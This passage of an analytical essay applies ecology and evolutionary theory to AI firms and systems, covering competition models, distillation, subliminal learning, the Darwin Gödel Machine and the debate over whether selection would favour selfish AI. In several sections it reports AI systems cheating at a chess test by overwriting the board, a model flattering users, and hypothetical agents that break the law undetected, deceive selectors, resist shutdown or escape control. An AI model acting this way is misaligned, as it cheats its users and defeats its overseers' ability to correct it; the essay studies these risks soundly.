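dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the firms' capacities, the number of customers each would reach if it had the market to itself. The overlap α₁₂ measures the second firm's effect on the first, and α₂₁ measures the first firm's effect on the second. If α₁₂ is 0.5, every two customers of the second firm take up room for one customer of the first. In this model, neither firm feeds on the other, and each would do better if its rival disappeared.

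Suppose the first firm is a model developer with a capacity of 100 and the second is a start-up with a capacity of 80, in thousands of customers. The start-up's overlap on the developer is 0.5, and the developer's overlap on the start-up is 0.6. Growth stops when N₁ = 100 − 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 80 − 0.6N₁, which gives about 86 for the developer and 29 for the start-up. The start-up survives but is much smaller than it would be alone. The table shows what happens as the developer's product becomes a closer substitute and everything else stays the same.

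| Developer's overlap on the start-up | Developer's customers (thousands) | Start-up's customers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 86 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

The start-up disappears once the overlap reaches 0.8, the start-up's capacity divided by the developer's. At 0.9, a developer with 100 customers takes up room for 90 of the start-up's customers, but the start-up has room for only 80. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how long this takes but not the outcome, so in this example a start-up that is growing fast may still eventually disappear.

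Growth of the whole market doesn't save the start-up either. If both capacities double, it still disappears with an overlap of 0.9, while with an overlap of 0.6 the developer and the start-up settle at about 171 and 57. Executives who say that AI is growing fast enough for everyone are right only if the smaller firm's capacity grows faster than its rival's, or if the products become less alike. An early lead can decide the outcome only if both overlaps are high. In this example the start-up's overlap on the developer would have to exceed 1.25, so the developer would lose more than one customer for each one the start-up won. That can happen where customers bring others with them, as on a messaging service.

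Biologists have seen both results in the laboratory. In the 1930s Georgy Gause grew single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes. One species, *P. caudatum*, died out when it shared its food with *P. aurelia*, but it survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube. Someone who knew only that all three ate microbes could not have predicted these different outcomes.

To judge how much a developer and a start-up compete, someone has to measure how readily customers replace one's product with the other's, not just whether both sell coding assistants. Competition authorities do this with diversion ratios. A diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving a product, for example after its price rises, who move to a particular rival. An outage at one company offers a similar test. An investor could also compare a start-up's sales before and after a developer's launch, separately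 for the kinds of customer the new product serves and the kinds it doesn't. The fall in legal publishers' share prices in February 2026 reflected investors' expectations of the overlap rather than a measurement of it.

The equations are still a simplification. They hold capacities and overlaps constant, while AI companies change their products every few months. They also treat the developer only as a rival, but a start-up that uses the developer's model benefits from it, and the developer earns money when the start-up succeeds. A measured overlap would be the net effect of competition and mutual benefit, and could be negative for some pairs of firms.

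### Food webs and trade webs

Miller and Drexler (1988) drew a more basic contrast between nature and markets. In *Comparative Ecology*, they compared the strategies that each rewards, to learn which one a designer should imitate to get programs that solve problems together. An animal can take food by force, so predators evolve better "teeth" and prey evolve better "armor", broad terms that include a cheetah's legs and a skunk's scent. The prey loses more than the predator gains, and both use a lot of resources in the contest.

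In the idealised market that Miller and Drexler describe, nobody can seize anything, so the only way to get something is to offer its owner something she would rather have. They suggest distinguishing trade from predation by checking whether both sides try to make the transaction happen. Sellers advertise and buyers look for them, but gazelles don't try to attract predators. By this test, a start-up that signs up for a model and the developer that attracts it with free credits and technical support are trading partners.

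Miller and Drexler accept that markets also contain hostile relationships, most often between producers in one industry, but these producers compete to serve customers better. Competition in biology is also fiercest among species that live in the same way. They argue that species with different ways of life are connected mainly by predation, while different industries are connected mainly by trade, which is why ecology textbooks contain food webs and economics textbooks contain maps of trade.

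The argument from textbooks is weaker now, and Miller and Drexler were wrong to call symbiosis unusual. Animals pollinate most species of flowering plant, most land plants have fungi in their roots that help to feed them, and ecologists now map these partnerships as networks too. Their other premise, that predation is forced and trade mostly is not, doesn't depend on how common either is. It also matters when one AI company buys another. In Moore's account of the drug industry, most of the pioneering biotechnology companies ended up with older firms, and Hoffmann-La Roche paid $2.1 billion for 60% of Genentech in 1990. The sellers may have had few alternatives, but unlike prey, they were paid.

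### Partners, dependants and copiers

Voluntary exchange can still leave one side in a weak position. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers suffered because its supplier withdrew access, whereas prey are not harmed when a predator loses interest in them.

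Prey should keep away from predators, but a company that depends on one supplier needs the opposite defence, which is to add suppliers. It should test its product on a second model before it has to switch. Intel and Microsoft protected themselves in a similar way by selling to IBM's rivals. A start-up can also ask for a notice period in its contract, a defence that prey don't have.

Large partnerships are harder to classify because money and services flow in several directions. Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, when it was also OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing. If Microsoft lost a sale of AI products to OpenAI, it could still gain from that sale as an investor. Calling either company the predator would hide most of these ties. It is more informative to ask, for each flow, who gains, who could stop it, and how soon the other side could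 find a replacement.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is closer to predation. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but disputes arise when a rival does it without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. The stronger model's owner sells its outputs but forbids customers to use them to build competing models, so it has not agreed to this use. The rival also depends on having a better model to learn from.

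But copying a model's behaviour takes nothing away from the original. Miller and Drexler point out that animals can transfer or use up food energy but cannot create more of it, so whatever a predator gains, its prey has lost. Copying harms the original developer later, if customers choose the copy, and the size of the harm again depends on the overlap. A distilled model sold only in countries where the original is unavailable will take few of its customers. The same model offered to the original's existing users at a tenth of the price could take many. And while a predator starves without prey, the copier would keep everything it had already learned if the original developer went out of business.

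Miller and Drexler's paper contains a closer comparison, with mimicry. They count reliable identities among the main advantages of markets over nature, where harmless flies pass for wasps. A company that opens accounts under false names to collect a rival's outputs defeats that protection. The natural remedy is to check who the customers are and enforce the contract. Developers also protect themselves by hiding information, much as a tortoise uses its shell. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Like a shell, this protection has a drawback, which falls partly on honest customers because they can't read the reasoning to see where an answer went wrong.

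## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Companies can imitate rivals but can't copy themselves, so natural selection doesn't fit them well. It fits software better, because anyone who has the files can copy them exactly at almost no cost. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on the variation. But people copy the parts of an AI product separately, and some parts meet these conditions better than others.

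### Prompts and agent templates

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Prompts differ in wording, and a copy keeps the original wording except where its new user changes it. People pass on the prompts that seem to work. If they are right about which ones work, all three conditions hold. But if they mostly copy prompts from people with many followers, a bad prompt can spread as easily as a good one, and the third condition fails.

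Researchers have also automated the process. In Promptbreeder, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model rewrites a population of prompts. The program repeatedly picks two prompts, tests both on sample questions, and replaces the worse one with a reworded copy of the better one. These prompts literally evolve, although the selection is artificial because the researchers chose the questions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reported an experiment with evolved prompts, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

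An agent template is the package of instructions, tools, settings and code that turns a language model into an agent. Users choose which templates to download, and programmers choose which to adapt. A copy inherits the whole package but usually not the model, which the agent reaches over the internet. When the developer updates the model, every agent that uses it changes at once, regardless of which template it was copied from. In the wolf example, pups whose legs were long because they ate well did not pass on their long legs. Similarly, copying a template does not pass on skill that comes from the model, so only the skill that comes from the template can evolve with it.

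Some templates include a memory file in which the agent saves notes as it works. A user who copies the whole folder copies the notes too, so the new agent starts with what the earlier one recorded, whereas wolf pups are not born knowing where their mother found prey.

### Model weights

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. A human child has dozens of new mutations, about one for every 100 million letters of DNA, and over many generations such changes provide plenty of variation. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Copying them normally introduces no errors, so even a million copies of one model provide no variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution for the same reason.

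Models differ from one another, and developers and users run many more copies of some than of others. This can change which models are common, but a new variant appears only when somebody trains another model.

It is also unclear how to count the population. A developer may run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that one failure can affect all of them. It draws on a biological model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which such shared risk changes what selection favours.

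Suppose that animals choose between two breeding places. The first yields three offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, and the second always yields one. Good and bad years are equally common. The first place is better on average, but a lineage whose members all choose it will die out in the first bad year. If a quarter of the members choose the first place and the rest choose the second, the lineage grows by half in good years and shrinks by a quarter in bad ones. Its long-run growth is about 6% a year, while a lineage whose members all choose the second place stays the same size.

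The mixed strategy works only if the animals choose independently. Instances of one model might do so, since language models usually generate words partly at random. But if a flaw in the weights leads every instance to make the same choice, the whole lineage is as vulnerable as a single animal.

### Two million models and their parents

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further on new examples. The new model starts with the old one's weights and ends with slightly different ones, so fine-tuning involves inheritance and variation. Developers decide which models have descendants by choosing which ones to fine-tune.

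*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some of the trees span nearly 40 generations. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned models. Most of the others were compressed versions, which people rarely develop further.

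Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short labels that record details such as licence, languages and task. They scored each pair of models by how many terms their labels shared, giving rare terms more weight. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones.

Sibling models on Hugging Face, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed 15% of its parent's traits at random, it would match its parent on 85% of them, but two siblings would match on only about 72%, because they would mostly have changed different traits. The siblings on Hugging Face tended to change the same traits in the same way.

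In 15% of about 320,000 recorded cases, the child model had a different licence from its parent, and most of these changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass on its terms, but models with that licence often had children whose licences don't require this. The child's task differed from the parent's in 23% of cases. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English or a few languages, and the children's documentation was on average about half as long.

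Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits are shaping models. That may be right, but these changes happened as models were copied. Licences would become more permissive even if every model had the same number of direct descendants, as long as the developers who made them kept relaxing the terms. To show selection, a study would have to find that models with permissive licences have more descendants *because* of their licences. It would also have to account for how well known the original developer was.

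Labels are also a poor substitute for DNA, because an uploader can change a model's licence without changing its weights. Fine-tuning software writes some of the documentation automatically, so sibling models may look alike partly because their makers used the same tools. The study shows that models have long, branching lines of descent, but not how faithfully behaviour passes from one model to the next.

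### Inheritance through training data

A model can also inherit behaviour from another model without receiving any of its weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a form of this called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student showed a preference for owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

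In later experiments, teachers passed on more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it would cheat at a chess test, for example by overwriting the board position. Students that learned from its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students that learned from an unaltered teacher's numbers cheated in at most 7%. In another experiment, a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name passed on part of the habit through numbers alone. Its student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's.

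Inheritance was incomplete in all these experiments, and some of them used a richer signal than ordinary text. The chess students, for example, were trained on the words or numbers the teacher produced and also on the probabilities it assigned to the most likely options at each step. Developers often distil models this way, but a company that copies a rival's model usually has access only to the finished text.

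Transfer also depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass between models with different bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many more trials with small models and found that some transfer occurred between unrelated ones. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any student in a comparison group did, with a median rise in the animal's probability of 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students passed that mark, with a median rise of less than one point.

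Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is too fragile to be a stable channel for passing on behaviour. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of that addition and on the student's standing instructions, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instructions again, but in only 1% when the instructions called it Qwen.

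Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to instructions is harder to dismiss. A trait that appears only in certain surroundings can still be heritable, as with plants that flower only after a cold winter, but a developer could easily miss such a trait in testing. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from a teacher's output therefore doesn't reliably keep it out of a closely related student.

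Models also learn from one another's output on purpose. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites documented cases in which models had generated over 98% of the data that developers used for alignment training. He shows that repeated training of this kind resembles genetic drift. A model that learns from a limited sample of its parent's output may never see the parent's rarest abilities, and then it can't pass them on. If every generation learns from n samples, the expected diversity after t generations is

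H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ,

where diversity means the chance that two samples differ, and H₀ is its starting value. With 200 samples per generation, about 61% of the diversity remains after 100 generations. Nothing has selected against the lost abilities. They were rare, and that was enough.

Fresh human data can slow the loss of diversity, as immigration does in a small animal population. In Gilestro's model, ten real examples per generation preserve about 95% of the original diversity, however much model output the developer adds to them. Protecting a particular rare ability takes far more real data. If the ability appears in one real example in 10,000, a developer who adds 10,000 real examples per generation has only a 63% chance of including it each time. Trained networks broadly followed the same pattern. An image generator trained only on its predecessors' pictures went from thirty kinds of image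 to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10% of the data was real.

Some models have two or more parents. In the nineteenth century, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare improvement would be halved at every mating and soon vanish. Biologists answered the objection when they understood that genes are passed on whole or not at all. Gilestro found that the objection does apply to models that learn from the average of their parents' outputs, because the averaging removes the benefit of having several parents. When he instead merged specialised language models in a way that kept each parent's strongest contribution, the merged model outperformed every parent.

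### Product lines

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude also come in successive versions, which vary in price, features and underlying models. A new version inherits code, data and the developers' experience from the old one. Managers decide what to release next based partly on what customers buy. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between products can meet Lewontin's conditions in this way. But they point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

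Good ideas also spread between product lines. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within six months DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released theirs. This mixes the ancestry of the product lines, but it does not stop evolution, since bacteria also swap genes and antibiotic resistance often spreads that way. The small number of leading product lines is a more serious difficulty. With only five or six, one manager's mistake can remove a good design, and it is hard to tell selection from luck.

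### More and less Darwinian

Several of these units meet Lewontin's conditions, at least roughly. But the conditions are so minimal that both a colony of bacteria and a range of phones can satisfy them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed treating evolution as a matter of degree. He compared populations along several dimensions, including how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Populations that score highly on all of these are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal.

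Boudry and Friederich use this framework to answer Hendrycks, and they consider a further dimension, foresight, the most important. People can use foresight both in designing new variants and in choosing which to keep. An aircraft engineer who understands aerodynamics, for example, does not have to try wings at random. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters more, because a breeder who waits for random mutations can still produce gentle dogs by breeding only from gentle ones. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think AI systems are still domesticated. The more foresight there is, the less we can infer from blind selection in the wild about how AI systems would evolve, including whether selfish traits would spread.

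But developers' foresight is limited because they don't fully understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Their comparison supports a narrower claim than they make, because breeders could see the traits they selected for, such as tameness. Developers can't deliberately select for or against a trait that doesn't show up in any test.

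### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two experiments with evolving programs fall at different points on this scale. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Random errors altered their code. When the memory filled, a routine called the reaper removed programs, usually starting with the oldest. Ray wrote the rules of the simulation and the first program, which was 80 instructions long, but he set no goal and did not choose which programs survived.

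Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Then parasites appeared, some only 45 instructions long, which had lost the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Some hosts became resistant, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites by taking over their processor time. Tierra is close to a paradigm case of natural selection, with accurate but imperfect copying, undirected mutation and no one choosing which programs survived. It is good evidence that programs can evolve unplanned ways of exploiting one another. But the programs were tiny, and Ray had built an environment in which success depended only on getting copied.

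The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent analyzed its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The system then tested the copy on programming tasks and kept it, even if the score had fallen, as long as it worked and could still edit code.

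After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. The archive helped because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents. The system did worse without an archive, or when the improved agents did not make the next changes. The gains also held with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The system had therefore improved something that agents inherit through the template, separately from the model.

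The agents meet Lewontin's conditions, but they are much less Darwinian than Tierra's programs. A language model proposed each change for a reason, and Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance what counted as success. Their rule for choosing parents favoured agents with high scores, and also those with few children so that the search would not concentrate on one family. Wild populations have no such rule. But no person chose the individual parents, so the process involved less foresight than a breeder uses in picking each pair of dogs.

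The agents couldn't change the rule for choosing parents, and they couldn't retrain the model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with more freedom, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Such systems reduce people's control over the process but don't necessarily make it blind. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system that planned its own successors would also be exercising foresight, so its evolution would not become more Darwinian just because people had stopped directing it. People would still have reason to worry about its plans.

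### Drexler's objection

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that biology gives people the wrong expectations about AI. He starts from the principle that "what survives determines what exists". An animal that dies before breeding leaves no offspring, so evolution has built self-preservation into every lineage. In machine learning, developers keep weights that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist.

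Drexler adds that an AI product often has no lasting individual to preserve. It may use dozens of models briefly, and separate copies can share what they learn. Even failures are useful, because training adjusts the same weights step by step, while a dead animal contributes nothing to the next generation. He concludes that AI systems will by default respond to requests without pursuing goals of their own. He compares their development to breeding livestock, and he worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways than about systems that fight to survive.

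Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that language models will "just sit there impassively" if nobody asks them anything. This is less true of agents such as OpenClaw, which runs tasks on a schedule and starts other agents, although a person has to install it first.

Drexler is right that ordinary training does not directly reward survival. But the distinction between parameters and whole systems does not rule out selection for self-preservation, because biologists make the same distinction between genes and animals. Genes have no desire to survive, yet natural selection has produced animals that flee from danger, because animals that flee leave more copies of the genes that make them do so. The same could happen in AI if whether a system stays in operation affects which parameters developers keep.

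Survival makes no difference when a model is learning to predict the next word in a fixed text. It may matter when an agent learns by trial and error on long tasks, since an agent that stops halfway gets no reward. It can also matter after release, when customers and managers decide which models stay in service and which ones the next models should imitate. Lewontin's conditions can hold even if nobody made survival the objective. A heritable trait can spread if it leads people to keep a model running and build on it.

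Drexler largely concedes this in a footnote, where he lists trial-and-error training, imitation of people, design choices and economic pressure as ways systems could come to preserve themselves. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people can change. The distinction is reasonable, but developers now train many agents by trial and error and sell them in a competitive market, so his exceptions cover a large part of current practice.

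OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrates both the pressure and people's control over it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users protested. Their attachment kept the model in service, although nobody had trained it to preserve itself. That attachment would amount to selection only if it also made the qualities they liked more common in later models, and OpenAI could decide whether that happened. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

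## Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

OpenAI could decide which of GPT-4o's traits later models would have, but Hendrycks expects developers to lose that kind of control as they compete. He argues that the most influential AI agents of the future will be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

Hendrycks defines "selfish" broadly, so that a system behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that does a clerk's job so cheaply that the firm dismisses the clerk has behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build smarter systems that they understand less well. By this definition the power loom was selfish, because it spread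 at the expense of hand weavers. The broad definition makes it easier to conclude that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming. The warning depends on the narrower claim that selection will favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and resist attempts to switch them off.

### How competition might reward selfishness

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents goals along with limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. If the rival's agent earns more, other companies will copy it.

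Hendrycks makes a similar argument about self-preservation. A firm is less likely to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily do without, even if nobody designed the first to protect itself. Competition also encourages managers to hand over more decisions to AI, and to check those decisions less after months without an error. Because AI systems can change much faster than animals breed, he thinks millions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime.

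The lawbreaking agent has an advantage only if its extra options are worth having. They may not be if it misjudges the risk of discovery or if customers avoid an agent that might cheat them too.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Some animals help others even when this reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Vampire bats regurgitate blood to feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. Hendrycks therefore considers whether the processes behind such behaviour could also make AI systems kind to people.

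Reciprocity, in which animals help those likely to return the favour, would last only as long as people had something to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and that very capable AI systems might have as little reason to cooperate with us.

Kin selection looks even less promising. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

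rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between people and AI systems r is zero, and no benefit is large enough. Copies of one model are as closely related as identical twins, so any favouritism of this kind would benefit other AI systems.

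Competition between groups can favour members who sacrifice for their group, but Hendrycks thinks that groups of only AI systems would outcompete groups that also include people. A highly intelligent AI might also work out that harming people is wrong, but he says this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the AI chooses to act on them.

These arguments give good reason to doubt that AI systems would become kind to people in the ways that animals became kind to one another. But Hamilton's rule also gives no reason to expect dogs to be gentle with people, yet many are, because people chose which ones to breed.

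### Remedies

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, safeguards inside AI systems, and institutions to restrain them, and he explains how each could fail.

Training can reward the wrong thing, which he illustrates with a Paris dog that got a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. He suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one flawed set of values. The system would simulate delegates for rival moral theories and follow the compromise they reach. But a system that recognises a test could behave well until its release, so he also wants tools for inspecting the inner workings of models and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them.

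His most unusual proposal is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems with different goals that would restrain any system that tried to dominate. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the coalition turned against people.

Hendrycks recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. He also advises governments not to give AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to remove harmful systems. He urges companies and countries to cooperate so that competition no longer drives development. This would weaken the selection pressure itself if it worked, but it requires rivals to trust one another.

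### Cowen's request for a model

In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to Hendrycks's argument. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen did not see how a purely verbal argument could justify such confidence. He wanted to see a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many.

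Cowen asked for a model with two assumptions. The first is that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as they do with employees whom they can't watch all day. If the systems shirked completely, people might stop investing in them. Cowen admitted that the long-run result was unclear, but he thought this was the main question to address.

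Selecting AI systems that please people gives less protection against selfish ones than it seems to. Hendrycks pointed out that an AI can spread by only appearing useful, and the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on short-term feedback. Contracts have a similar weakness because they reward what the customer can measure. They also work only on a system that values something people can withhold.

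Still, Cowen had found a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Whether selfish variants spread depends on how much more often people copy them than other variants and how often people remove them, and Hendrycks estimated neither. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* later modelled part of the problem, the reward people give to aligned systems.

### Dogs, airlines and reactors

Boudry and Friederich base their answer to Hendrycks on domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated by that criterion, because most choose their own mates, but dogs are a clearer case. Owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, so gentle dogs left more descendants. Fighting dogs became aggressive because their breeders wanted aggression. Lewontin's conditions hold for both kinds of dog, but whether the dogs become gentle or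 aggressive depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that it will act on AI, and these can hold even if people choose which individuals reproduce. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose breeding nobody controls. Hendrycks anticipates the complaint in an appendix, where he says that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether we call the selection artificial.

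That reply works only if the most competitive products tend to be selfish. Breeders can compete fiercely to produce docile animals. Some American cattle associations publish docility scores for bulls because ranchers want calves that are safe to handle. Boudry and Friederich also cite air travel, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

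Airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes, which are conspicuous and kill their own customers. But an AI that helps its user deceive somebody else may suit that user, so its maker loses fewer sales. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works, but they see no reason why either problem would favour selfishness in particular. Hendrycks also treats aviation as a model for regulation, but he wants the rules for AI to come before the accidents.

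Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. As Boudry and Friederich point out, a military could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. A system might also understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where its selfishness came from. That is correct, but the selfishness could come from something else, such as an accident of training, and deception could then protect it from removal. They would not call this Darwinian unless the selfishness built up over many generations without an effective response from developers. They admit that this distinction would be little comfort to the victims of a catastrophe.

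Biologists also disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control. They argue that these species emerged from a wider range of interactions, and that no existing definition consistently separates domestic populations from others. For AI, it is more useful to ask who can copy a system and who can stop the copying than whether it counts as domesticated.

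### Traits that nobody meant to breed

People can control which animals breed without controlling how the breed changes. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a chosen result, from unconscious selection, in which they keep the animals they like best and alter the breed without meaning to. In *On the Origin of Species* he described two English flocks of Leicester sheep, owned by Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess. Both men had bred purely from the same stock for more than fifty years. Neither had intended to create a new variety, but their flocks came to look like different varieties.

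Darwin also noticed that people who preserve a trait they value can preserve others along with it. In *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) write that he therefore thought unconscious selection might matter even more than methodical selection. They read him as placing methodical, unconscious and natural selection on a continuum. Traits selected unintentionally can be harmful. For example, breeders who selected chickens for rapid growth also produced birds with weak legs.

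A company that chooses between AI models by sales or test scores could likewise change a trait that it never measures, even if it controls every copy. The company would need to select for docility, or at least notice its absence, to get the benefit that Boudry and Friederich describe.

However, unconscious selection doesn't favour selfishness in particular. The Leicester sheep, for example, changed without becoming dangerous. To expect selfish AI systems, we need a reason why they would sell or score better. Hendrycks gives examples of possible reasons, but no measurements.

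### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in systems as simple as Tierra.

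Such systems could do harm without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. It also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

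Müller and colleagues suggest that AI could bring about a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) praises their analysis but finds too little evidence for such a transition so far, because the trends they cite also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Boudry first answered this question in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a commentary by him in July. His fullest answer is the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Its title refers to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who chops a runaway enchanted broom in two and ends up with two runaway brooms.

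One dispute is whether selecting for intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system get around its controls. Boudry replies that chess programs improved for decades, until they far surpassed any grandmaster, without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes code and uses the internet already has some of the abilities it would need to escape.

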